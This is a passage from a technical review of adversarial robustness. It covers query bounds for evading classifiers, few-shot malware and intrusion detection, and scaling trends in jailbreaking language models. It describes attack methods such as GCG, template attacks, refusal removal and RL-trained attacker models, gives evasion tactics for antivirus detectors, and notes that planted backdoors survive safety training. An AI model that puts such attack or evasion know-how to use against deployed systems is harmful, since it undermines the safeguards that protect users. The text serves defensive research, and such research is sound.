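Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The class averages are opposite vectors, θ and −θ, of length √d, so their entries are typically about 1 in size. Random noise with standard deviation σ is added to each number. The attacker sees the input and may change each number by up to ε.

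A natural way to learn is to multiply each of n examples by its label and average the results:

w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ) / n

The learner then classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x. One example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, even if w is mostly noise, because each of the d numbers adds a little evidence and the noise partly cancels out.

An attacker can prevent this cancellation by pushing every number by a small amount ε in the direction that w treats as evidence for the wrong class. This lowers the score for the right class by ε·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Noise in w makes this sum larger, so the learner's own errors strengthen the attack. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in w to σ/√n, so keeping that noise at a fixed level requires n to grow in proportion to σ². The noisiest data that a learner can still learn to classify from one example has σ² proportional to √d, so the number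 of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as √d.

A small colour image with 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072, and √d is about 55. Take σ² = √d, so that σ is about 7.4, and let ε be just below 0.5. The attacker's change to each number is then only a fifteenth of the noise. If every entry of θ is 1 or −1, a direct calculation gives these error rates:

| Examples | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
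|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 53% |
| 55 | almost 0% | 1.5% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learner can do much better than guessing under attack with fewer than ε²σ²/(8 ln d) examples. With these numbers, that bound is about 0.2 of an example, so it rules nothing out for images of this size. Their result describes how the requirement grows with d, and 55 illustrates that growth but is not a proven minimum for images.

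*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves that 4ε²√d examples, also about 55 here, are enough in the same setting. The theorem guarantees an error under attack of at most 0.1%, but only when ε²√d is above an unspecified constant. Here ε²√d is about 14 and the direct calculation gives an error of 1.5%, so 3,072 dimensions are too few for the guarantee to apply.

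Experiments with real images show a similar gap. Schmidt and colleagues trained a classifier to resist small changes to images of this size. Under attack, it classified its training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of new ones right.

The difficulty disappears for some kinds of data. In a second model, every number is either 1 or −1 before the attack. Rounding each number to the nearer of these values erases any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough.

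In the first model, an attack can also transfer without any queries. When there are too few training examples, an attacker who knows them can calculate one fixed change for each class that defeats every classifier trained on them about half the time, whatever the training method.

### Unlabelled data can close the gap

Carmon and colleagues showed that the extra examples don't need labels. A learner can train a first classifier on a few labelled examples, use it to label a large unlabelled collection, and train a second classifier on the result. The first classifier makes many mistakes, but it only has to be right more often than wrong, because its mistakes then weaken the signal without reversing it. Averaging over many examples removes the noise.

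Their theorem requires one labelled example and 288ε²√d unlabelled ones, or about 4,000 for d = 3,072 and ε near 0.5, though this guarantee also depends on an unspecified constant. The learner therefore needs more data in total but far fewer labels.

The method also worked on real images. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to 50,000 labelled ones and reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for an earlier method without the extra images. On photographs of house numbers, using the true labels for the extra images improved accuracy by at most one percentage point over using the same images without them.

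Two other papers reached similar conclusions. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), unlabelled images gave more than 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proved that, for a similar model, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning when unlabelled data is plentiful.

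This is encouraging for providers, who have huge amounts of unlabelled traffic. Piet and colleagues used much the same idea when they retrained their jailbreak detector each week on its own labels. But jailbreaks are rare in real traffic, and Carmon and colleagues found that if only a tenth of the unlabelled data is relevant, the learner needs ten times as many relevant examples, and so a hundred times as much data in total. The theory also assumes that no attacker has planted any of the data.

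### How many queries it takes to evade a simple filter

A separate line of theory concerns how many queries an attacker needs. In 2005, Lowd and Meek posed the problem of an attacker whose ideal message is blocked by a filter, and who wants to find a similar one that gets through using as few queries as possible. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) explains that they solved it for linear classifiers by working out where the boundary between blocked and allowed messages lies.

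A linear filter adds up weighted features and blocks a message if the total is too high. An attacker with one blocked message and one allowed message can find the boundary between them by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance. Doing this for each of d features reveals their relative weights in about 10·d queries, or roughly 31,000 for d = 3,072. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features, whereas testing every combination of d yes-or-no features would take 2^d queries.

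*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the result to filters for which either the blocked or the allowed messages form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. One example is an anomaly detector that allows everything within a certain distance of normal traffic. The attacker only needs to find an allowed message close to the ideal one, which doesn't require mapping the filter's whole boundary. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) notes that the number of queries is still only polynomial in the number of features and the required precision.

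### What the theory leaves out for language models

Schmidt and colleagues' attacker can change each number by at most a small amount, ε. Someone writing a jailbreak can replace every word of a request as long as the answer is still useful to them, so there is no obvious equivalent of ε. Nasr and colleagues draw a related contrast between language-model attacks and attacks on image classifiers, which have clean definitions and strong automated methods. The jailbreak writer's greater freedom should make defence harder than the Gaussian model suggests.

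However, the learner in that model starts with no information about θ, while a language model has already learned a great deal about harmful requests. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge could get around their lower bound. Activation consistency training may have achieved so much with about 100 pairs because it only had to connect disguised requests to a refusal that the language model had already learned.

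The evasion results assume that each query returns only "blocked" or "allowed", which is at most one bit. A chat model's reply can also reveal which part of a request caused the refusal, or give part of the answer. Nasr and colleagues' search used this extra information, and the model that wrote its attacks could already produce many common strategies. Both advantages may help explain why the search typically succeeded within 13 to 110 queries, whereas mapping a linear filter with a few thousand features takes tens of thousands. The set of inputs that a language model refuses is also unlikely to be convex, so the polynomial bound doesn't apply directly.

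These results assume that the filter doesn't change during the search. If the provider retrains it partway through, some of the answers the attacker has already received may no longer be true, and the attacker needs more queries to find out which ones.

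## Detecting new network attacks and malware from a few labelled cases

Security teams used machine learning to detect network intrusions and malware long before anyone built guards for chat models, but they rarely had enough labelled attacks. In 2018, speakers at the RSA security conference argued that this shortage made AI-based attacks easier to build than AI-based defences.

An expert has to examine a suspicious program to label it, whereas an attacker finds out whether an attack works by trying it. Attackers can also manage with less reliable tools. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) points out that they often need a tool to work only once, while a defence has to keep working as conditions change. If detectors could learn to recognise a new attack from five or ten labelled cases, attackers would plausibly lose much of this advantage.

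### Placing a new attack by its distance

A few-shot detector does most of its learning before the new attack appears. It trains on many examples of past traffic or programs until it represents similar cases by similar lists of numbers. It then classifies each new case by how close its list is to those of a few labelled cases.

Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, describe a detector of this kind for Windows malware. A neural network turns each program into 32 numbers. Training compares three programs at a time: a program a, a program p from the same malware family, and a program n from a different one. If D is the squared distance between two programs' lists of numbers, training reduces

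max{0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m}

This is zero once the program from the other family is farther away than the relative by at least a margin m.

When a new family appears, the detector averages the numbers for K labelled examples to make a prototype, then assigns later programs to the nearest prototype, without changing the network. If members of the family vary around its true average with total variance s², the squared distance from a new member to the prototype averages s²(1 + 1/K). That is 2s² with one example, 1.1s² with ten and 1.05s² with twenty, so examples beyond the first ten or so should add little.

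FARM's accuracy improved much more between one and ten examples per family than between ten and twenty. With three unfamiliar families to choose from, it was right 79% of the time after one example of each, 87.5% after ten and 88.4% after twenty. With eight families, the figures were 65%, 77% and 78%. These counts exclude the 3,200 labelled programs from other families used to train the network beforehand.

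In a harder test, the detector also had to find the new family itself. It set aside programs that were far from every known family, and made a prototype once at least ten of them formed a cluster. It then recognised 77% of the new family's programs on average, and 98% of the programs it assigned to the family belonged there. It recognised only 45% of programs from a family called vobfus, which often installs malware from two families in the training data. The network placed vobfus close to those two families.

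Every program in these tests was malware, so the results show how well FARM tells families apart, but not how often it would mistake a harmless program for malware.

### Learning what normal traffic looks like

Anomaly detection needs no attack examples, because it learns from normal activity and flags whatever doesn't fit. *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026), for instance, trains a model to predict the next packet in harmless connections, so an unusual connection has high perplexity, meaning the model predicts it poorly. The paper then fine-tunes the model on about two million labelled flows (connection summaries) to detect attacks more precisely.

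Unusual traffic is often harmless, though. A company that introduces a new service can set off many false alarms. *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) compared anomaly detectors with few-shot ones. The paper's own detector learns from triplets, as FARM does, and then classifies each flow by a vote among the most similar labelled flows. It received 10 examples of each attack type and 10,000 normal flows. The table gives detection rates calculated from the paper's averages.

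| Detector | CICIDS2017: attacks detected | CICIDS2017: false positive rate | Lycos2017: attacks detected | Lycos2017: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkie and colleagues' few-shot detector | 84% | 0.01% | 97% | 0.15% |
| RENOIR, an earlier detector trained on both kinds of traffic | 79% | 3.2% | 98% | 0.66% |
| Autoencoder, an anomaly detector | 59% | 0.79% | 46% | 2.0% |

The few-shot detector did better than the autoencoder on both measures, so even ten examples of each attack type helped. But the test was fairly easy. Both datasets come from the same recorded traffic, and the researchers split each one at random, so the test attacks came from the same period as the training attacks. They also left out the rarest attacks, for which defenders most need few-shot learning, because so few cases would have made the results too noisy.

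### Language models with five examples

A language model can read a network flow as text and classify it from examples in the prompt. *Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) tested this with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and with Jev, a new model that returns probabilities instead of writing text. The test used 2,000 flows from NSL-KDD, an old public dataset. These included 1,126 attacks, 300 of which belonged to types absent from the training data. Tests with five examples used one of normal traffic and one from each of four broad attack categories. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published figures.

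| Detector | Labelled examples | Known attack types detected | New attack types detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | None | 66.5% | 62.2% | 2.4% |
| Jev | 5 | 79.0% | 74.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5 | 86.6% | 71.3% | 6.6% |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 5 | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Random forest | Full training set | 76.4% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Isolation forest, an anomaly detector | Normal traffic only | 64.3% | 57.3% | 2.1% |

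With five examples, the random forest flagged almost everything. With the full training set, it rarely raised false alarms but missed about three-quarters of the new attack types, partly because every detector used the same fixed cut-off. The fully trained forest ranked attacks above normal traffic about as well as the two prompted models, so a lower cut-off would have caught more attacks.

Five examples raised Jev's detection rate but doubled its false positives, and 40 examples brought no further improvement. Jev detected only 15% of the new attacks that try to gain access from another computer, and Gemini detected only 7%. The NSL-KDD dataset has been public for so long that it may have been in both models' training data.

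Smaller language models did worse in an earlier test. Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Words*, gave a model with 3 billion parameters one or two examples and some handwritten warning signs. The model detected 66% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 27%. In another run, the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best F1, a score that combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are real. The model then caught all 849 attacks but flagged 750 of 851 harmless flows. Its F1 was 0.69, barely above the 0.67 that a detector gets on a balanced test by flagging everything.

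Most of this research reports F1 scores. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Roszeitis, Jüttner and Buchmann, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found F1 scores from 0.673 to 0.995 on the CICIDS2017 dataset alone. None of the studies trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another, so it is unclear how well these detectors would work on an unfamiliar network.

### Why most alarms are false

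On a real network, attacks are a tiny share of events. Let π be that share, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a million events include 10 attacks, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and has a 0.1% false positive rate. It detects about 10 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 100 is real. Catching every attack would hardly change that proportion. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

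Test sets contain so many attacks that they hide the problem of false alarms. In Severo and colleagues' test, 56% of the flows were attacks, and 95% of Jev's alarms after five examples were real. In a million events with 10 attacks, the same detector would find about eight of the attacks and raise about 49,000 false alarms. Wilkie and colleagues' detector would raise far fewer, about 100 or 1,500, depending on which dataset the network resembled.

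One remedy is to check the alarms with a second detector. Gemini cost about $1,650 per million flows in Severo and colleagues' test, so checking the 1,000 alarms in the example would cost less than $2. If the two detectors made independent errors, about 66 false alarms and eight attacks would remain, and about one alarm in nine would be real. That assumption is optimistic, because both detectors may well flag harmless traffic that is unusual.

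Defenders also need a lot of data to show that a detector's false positive rate is low. If the true rate is f, the chance of no errors in n harmless cases is (1 − f)^n. For f = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 cases, so a defender needs about 3,000 harmless cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If there is one error, the defender needs about 4,700 cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 cases without an error. The cases must also resemble the traffic on the defender's own network.

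Some malware studies test on far fewer harmless files. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (Chawla and Prasad, 2026), a fine-tuned language model wrongly flagged 6 of 28 harmless files, which the researchers had deliberately chosen to resemble malware. With so few files, the true error rate on harmless files like these could be anywhere from about 8% to 41%.

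Examples of normal traffic also help a detector learn. When Wilkie and colleagues increased the number of normal flows from 1,000 to 20,000, with 160 examples of each attack type, their detector's false positive rate on CICIDS2017 fell from 0.46% to 0.006%, while its detection rate fell only from 87% to 84%. On Lycos2017, increasing the number of attack examples from 10 to 160 per type raised the detection rate from 97% to 99.5%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 0.15% to 0.58%. If 10 in every million events are attacks, that means 4,300 more false alarms and 0.3 more attacks detected per million events. A detector that learns from few attacks can therefore still need tens of thousands of normal examples, though most networks can easily supply them.

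Finding the few attack examples is harder. Analysts who picked events at random would examine 100,000 on average for each attack they found. Analysts who examined only the alarms in the example would need about 100 for each attack, or about 1,000 for a set of ten. The detector reduces the number of events to examine by a factor of a thousand, but only for attacks it already detects. Few-shot learning has therefore reduced the labelling bottleneck of 2018 but not removed it.

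### How detectors age

A detector also needs new examples because attacks change. Guldemir and colleagues cite a malware detector whose performance fell from 99% to 76% within six months. They also cite work in which detectors did up to 50% worse on later data than on a random mix of old and new. Results from random splits, like Wilkie and colleagues', therefore likely overstate how well detectors will do on later data.

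Malware classifiers age at very different speeds. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested three malware detectors on programs that first appeared between June 2023 and December 2024. The F1 scores of the two conventional detectors fell by only 3.4 and 4.3 points from the earliest quarter of the test programs to the latest. *AndroTruth* (2025) trained a classifier to name Android malware families and tested it on later samples of the same families. Its accuracy was about 3% when the later samples began in 2020 or 2021, and 76% when they began in 2022. Naming a family is harder than recognising malware, so the 3% accuracy doesn't mean that a detector would have missed 97% of the samples.

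A detector can seem outdated because it was tested on a different dataset. In *Moirae* (2026), one conventional Android detector reached only 25% accuracy on a collection that contained newer malware. The collection also differed from the training data in other ways, so the newer malware may explain only part of the drop.

Even within known families, FARM was less accurate on newer variants, correctly classifying 81% of them compared with 97% of held-out programs from its original data. It classified all the newer variants correctly in two families but only 49% in another. Adding prototypes made from at least ten unfamiliar variants raised the average F1 from 0.90 to 0.95. Few-shot learning helps defenders here because they can update the detector without retraining the network.

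Malware detectors built on language models may go out of date more slowly because the models have already been trained on a lot of code. Chawla and Prasad fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 files from 2017, half of them malware, and tested it on 120 malicious programs from 2025. Fine-tuning raised its detection rate from 59% to 84%, so the old examples were still useful eight years later. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) tested a detector on 959 malicious Python packages published after its language model's training data ended. It caught 98.75% of them. The reported accuracy and precision imply a false positive rate of about 2%, which would still be a problem if nearly all packages were harmless.

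### Small changes that evade a detector

Attackers can evade a detector even before it becomes outdated. Hoffman describes researchers who reverse-engineered a commercial antivirus program and found that it strongly associated certain character sequences with harmless files. Attaching one of these sequences to malware, without changing the malware's own code, made the program classify it as harmless. The researchers had to study the detector closely first, but once attackers know such a trick, they can use it on many files. Inputs that fool one detector also often fool others trained for the same task.

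Few-shot detectors have the same weakness if they measure similarity by features that an attacker can easily alter. Malware authors often pack their programs, compressing or encrypting the code so that it is restored only when the program runs. Guldemir and colleagues tested FARM only on unpacked malware and note that packing makes generalisation harder for detectors that inspect files. Ten unpacked examples might therefore help little against packed copies of the same program. As with jailbreaks, attackers can also test changes against a detector until one evades it.

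Hoffman argues that making a detector resist such tricks often makes it less accurate on ordinary cases, because the clues that mislead it are useful most of the time. Since most events are harmless, even a small rise in the false positive rate creates many false alarms. If a more robust detector had a rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, analysts would face another 1,000 false alarms per million harmless events.

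### Retraining on selected labels

Defenders can slow a detector's ageing by retraining it, but they can't label every new sample. Guldemir and colleagues cite an industry count of more than 300,000 new Windows malware detections a day. A team that labels 100 a day would cover fewer than one in 3,000.

Active learning makes better use of those labels. Experts label only the cases that should improve the detector most, such as those it classifies with the least confidence. *CITADEL* (2025) combines this with learning from unlabelled programs, so the detector can keep adapting with a limited number of new labels. *ADAPT* (2025) avoids new expert labels by training the detector on its own predictions, as Piet and colleagues did with their jailbreak detector, and probably has the same weakness against completely new attacks.

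Once FARM has a prototype for a new family, built from a few examples, it collects programs that match the prototype and retrains the whole network when it has at least 100. Retraining raised the average F1 for new families from 0.85 to 0.94, and for one family, vobfus, from 0.61 to 0.99. It didn't help every family, and the score for virut fell slightly. The prototype allows a quick but imperfect response while the detector gathers enough data to retrain. Attackers could try to plant misleading programs among those it collects, as they can with the examples for a jailbreak guard.

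### Signals that are harder to change

Detectors can also need fewer new labels if they rely on what an attack has to do. A malware author can easily change a file's name or add harmless text, but a program that steals passwords still has to read them and send them somewhere. *AsmRAG* compares programs by what their code does, and its F1 fell by only 1.7 points over the test period. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* trains a detector to ignore features that disappear as malware changes and to use stable patterns in the order in which a program's instructions can run. It reports a significant improvement on changed malware, including samples that security companies reported in 2024.

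Network detectors can similarly analyse several connections together. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites Sommer and Paxson's 2010 argument that what a detector can observe may not show whether an action is malicious. A single connection may look normal even if it is one step in an attack. Models that track the links between connections have more evidence, and an attacker would have to disguise the whole sequence to evade detection.

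Harmless programs sometimes do the same things as malware. *From Signals to Behaviors* (2026) used language models to judge Android apps by their behaviour. In a test on later data, the system wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless apps when it used GPT-5.2. It wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless apps with special privileges and missed 20% of malware. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, it missed less malware but wrongly flagged 22.2% of the privileged apps. Analysing one app with GPT-5.2 cost about $1.23, so the method is more practical for checking alarms than for screening every app.

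## What happens to the balance as models grow

A better language model can make a detector more accurate without any new labelled attacks, but it can also make an attacker more effective. Several experiments have varied the size or ability of the attacker, the target or both, and these come closest to showing which side gains as models improve.

### Training larger models to resist attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most were classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, so they resemble guard models more than chatbots. The strongest of the three attacks they tried was GCG, which in this study added ten tokens to each text to change the model's answer.

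Larger size alone made models harder to attack on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

The researchers then trained the classifiers to resist attacks. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they were more sample-efficient. They still used more computing in total, because each round takes more computing on a larger model.

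In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the Pythia data and estimated that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much compute to defend. Pretraining it takes ten times as much, so defence becomes a smaller share of the total.

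### Attack is ahead at the sizes tested

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computing an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after a given amount of defensive training. On logarithmic axes the results lie roughly on straight lines, which amounts to

A = c · D^s

where A is the attacker's computing, D is the defender's, s is the slope and c depends on the model. The slope was below 1 for every model they studied, so if both sides double their computing, the attacker comes out ahead. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who spends ten times as much forces the attacker to spend only 3.2 times as much. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

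However, c rose with model size. In the example, if both sides spend ten times as much and the defender also moves to a model whose c is more than 3.2 times higher, the defender gains. Howe and colleagues conclude that defence could eventually win if this trend continues, but they don't show that it will.

The comparison also leaves out how often each side has to use its compute. The defender trains a model once, while the attacker in these tests had to run GCG separately on every input. A slope below 1 shows which side gains more from additional compute, but it doesn't show which side uses more in total.

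Attacks that need less computing than GCG may not get much harder as models grow. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the computing needed to jailbreak Qwen2.5 chat models on half of HarmBench's requests. Between the models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the computing needed rose 20-fold for GCG, which requires the model's weights, but only 2.8-fold for an attack that fills in ready-made templates. Within ten tries, the templates worked for 99% of requests on the smaller model and 94% on the larger.

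Much of the 20-fold rise probably comes from running a model 14 times as large, not from needing more steps. But *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, a 2025 paper on another attack that uses the weights, reports a large increase in steps, from an average of about 2 rounds for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 56 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The attack eventually broke all 40 models tested, and larger versions were generally harder to break, with some exceptions. On a hosted service, the provider pays to run the target, so the attacker would notice extra queries but not the cost of running a larger model.

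### The gap between attacker and target

The attacker's model may matter as much as the target model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 22 attacking models and 29 targets. They first fine-tuned the attacking models on about 1,500 harmful examples, which removed their refusals. The attackers then used four methods, including PAIR and Crescendo, with up to 25 tries at each request.

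More capable models, as measured by the knowledge and reasoning test MMLU-Pro, were better attackers and usually harder targets. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two scores. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, the median fit across targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 · [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The table gives the success rates that this formula predicts.

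| Attacker's score | Target scores 50% | Target scores 65% | Target scores 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 13% | 4% |
| 65% | 57% | 31% | 11% |
| 80% | 83% | 63% | 31% |

If attackers and defenders always use equally capable models, the predicted attack success rate stays at 31% however good the models become, so equal progress favours neither side. But a target that stays in service while attackers get better models becomes easier to break. For a target that scores 65%, the predicted attack success rate rises from 31% to 63% when attackers move from a model that scores 65% to one that scores 80%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend testing deployed systems again whenever a much stronger open model appears.

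A developer with a stronger model than anyone else can reverse this by deploying it as the target. An attacker limited to a model that scores 65% succeeds 11% of the time against a target that scores 80%. The developer can also use the model as a guard or to find attacks before others do, but if the model is unused, the gap between public attackers and deployed targets doesn't change.

The judge that rates the attempts mattered less than the attacker. With the same attacker, a better judge picked the best attempt more often, but the success rate over all 25 attempts hardly changed. Judge feedback therefore helped attackers choose among their attempts but not write better ones.

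The formula excludes several early Llama models because they were much harder to break than their scores predicted. Llama 2 was known for also refusing harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained on attacks. Careful safety training can evidently outweigh a large gap in general ability. The test score is also a poor guide near its maximum, where a difference of 2.5 points (95% against 97.5%) counts about as much in the formula as a 15-point difference between lower scores.

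### Evidence from newer models

Panfilov and colleagues predict that more capable models will be harder for people to jailbreak. A large public competition gives only weak support for this. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to attack agents built on 13 models. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success. With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with either a strong relationship or none.

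Differences between developers were clearer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the success rate fell from 1.3% for the least capable model to 0.5% for the most capable. Greater capability may help models resist attacks when the developer's safety methods stay similar, though three models are too few to establish this.

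Attacks from the competition also transferred better from strong models to weak ones than the reverse. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. Someone who practises on a weak open model may therefore gain little against a strong hosted one.

General ability doesn't reliably make a model a good attacker either. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) told four reasoning models to jailbreak nine others through conversation. DeepSeek-R1 got at least one target to give the most harmful type of answer for 90% of requests, while Qwen3 235B did so for 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy or began defending the target. Hagendorff and colleagues used models as released, whereas Panfilov and colleagues had removed their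 attackers' refusals, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

Removing a model's refusals isn't enough to make it a better attacker, however. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters up to five turns to jailbreak GPT-4.1. The original model succeeded on 60% of HarmBench requests, and a version whose refusals had been removed with GRP-Obliteration succeeded on 55%. After reinforcement learning on attacks, the success rate was 91%. A model half the size reached 84.5% after the same kind of training.

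A small model trained to attack can therefore do better than a larger model with only more general ability, which the capability-gap formula would not predict. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that trained attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets. However, the larger trained attacker succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of requests against three models it hadn't trained on, though all three were small.

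### Training attacker and defender together

In the experiments so far, at least one side stayed fixed. Some developers now train both, so that each learns from the other's latest version. In their AdvGRPO method, Bullwinkel and colleagues updated the attacker for ten steps, then the defender for ten, and repeated this until neither improved much.

Two other methods use the same idea. In Self-RedTeam, which *MAGIC* (2026) describes, a single model plays both attacker and defender. In AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), they are separate models. The table compares the resulting defenders, all based on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound harmful.

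| Training method | Attacker | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 4.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | The defender itself | 16.8% | 41.1% | 17.2% |
| AdvGame | 7 billion parameters | 4.7% | 8.5% | 18.8% |
| AdvGRPO | 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| AdvGRPO | 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 6.4% |

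AdvGRPO produced a stronger defender when the attacker was stronger. Some of the improvement may come from refusing more requests of every kind, since the defender also refused more of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, 11.2% with the larger attacker compared with 4.4% with the smaller. AdvGame stopped more attacks with the smaller attacker but refused far more of the harmless requests in XSTest, so the training method mattered at least as much as the attacker's size.

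When neither model had any earlier training for its role, the defender soon dominated, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. But a defender that meets only weak attacks learns little. Without a head start for the attacker, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 22% to 32%, though results varied widely between runs. The attackers also tended to settle on a few tricks, which may explain why the defenders did worse against other kinds of jailbreak.

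OpenAI used a much larger version of this approach to train GPT-Red, a model that looks for attacks on the company's own systems. It trained against many defenders at once, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success fell each time the defender learned to block a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better at breaking nearly all versions of the defender, so they hadn't simply adapted to the latest one.

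OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks is the clearest case of a developer using a strong private attacker for defence. GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in a prompt-injection exercise that was not part of the training. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could query GPT-5.6 during the test, but nobody had retrained it against the new model, and Shah and colleagues' results on prompt injection show how much difference such retraining can make. On some other sets of attacks and tasks kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted attacks only a little over 50% of the time.

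Few outside attackers could afford that much training. GPT-Red also often received the probabilities that the defending model gave to each token, which a user of a hosted service may not get. These advantages depend on GPT-Red staying private. When Wallace and colleagues replayed its attacks on older GPT-5 models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earliest ones, so a leaked copy of GPT-Red could be especially dangerous to systems that still use older models.

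### Separating sample efficiency from size

These experiments show what happens when models improve, but most don't show how much of the change comes from learning from fewer examples. A larger model usually also knows more, and may accept longer prompts or have had better safety training. Panfilov and colleagues gave every attacker the same number of tries, so a stronger attacker might have won because it knew better strategies from the start, even if it learned nothing from the target's replies.

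Safety training can change how much computing an attack needs, even when the model's size stays the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after successive stages of training. After the model learned to imitate good answers, template attacks needed 5.7 times as much computing to succeed on half the requests. That was about twice the effect of going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in their Qwen2.5 test. Two later stages of training lowered the computing needed to 2.8 times the original. Comparisons between models from different developers therefore provide very little evidence about sample efficiency.

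Howe and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because all the Pythia models learned from the same text and the researchers counted training rounds. But larger models often started out more robust, and models of different sizes then improved at similar rates. Suppose each round halves the odds that an attack succeeds. A model that starts at even odds needs five rounds to get below 5%, while one that starts at eight to one in the attacker's favor needs eight. The first model needs fewer examples because it started out more robust, not because it learns more from each one.

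The examples also differed in strength. The researchers planned 5 rounds for the largest Pythia model and 60 for the smallest, and increased the attack from 8 to 64 GCG steps over the planned rounds. By the fifth round, the attacks had reached 64 steps for the largest model but only about 13 for the smallest. The larger model may have learned more from the same number of examples partly because its examples were stronger.

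Whether larger models gained more from training than small ones also depended on the attack. Larger models' training carried over better than small models' did when the attacker moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. Training on random tokens, a much weaker attack than GCG, helped small models resist GCG more than it helped large ones.

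Canale's later pilot kept the training method the same across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed a planted backdoor. The number of examples needed varied by at most a factor of about two across a 144-fold range of model sizes, which suggests that size had little effect on this kind of repair. When the defender didn't know the trigger, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five sizes.

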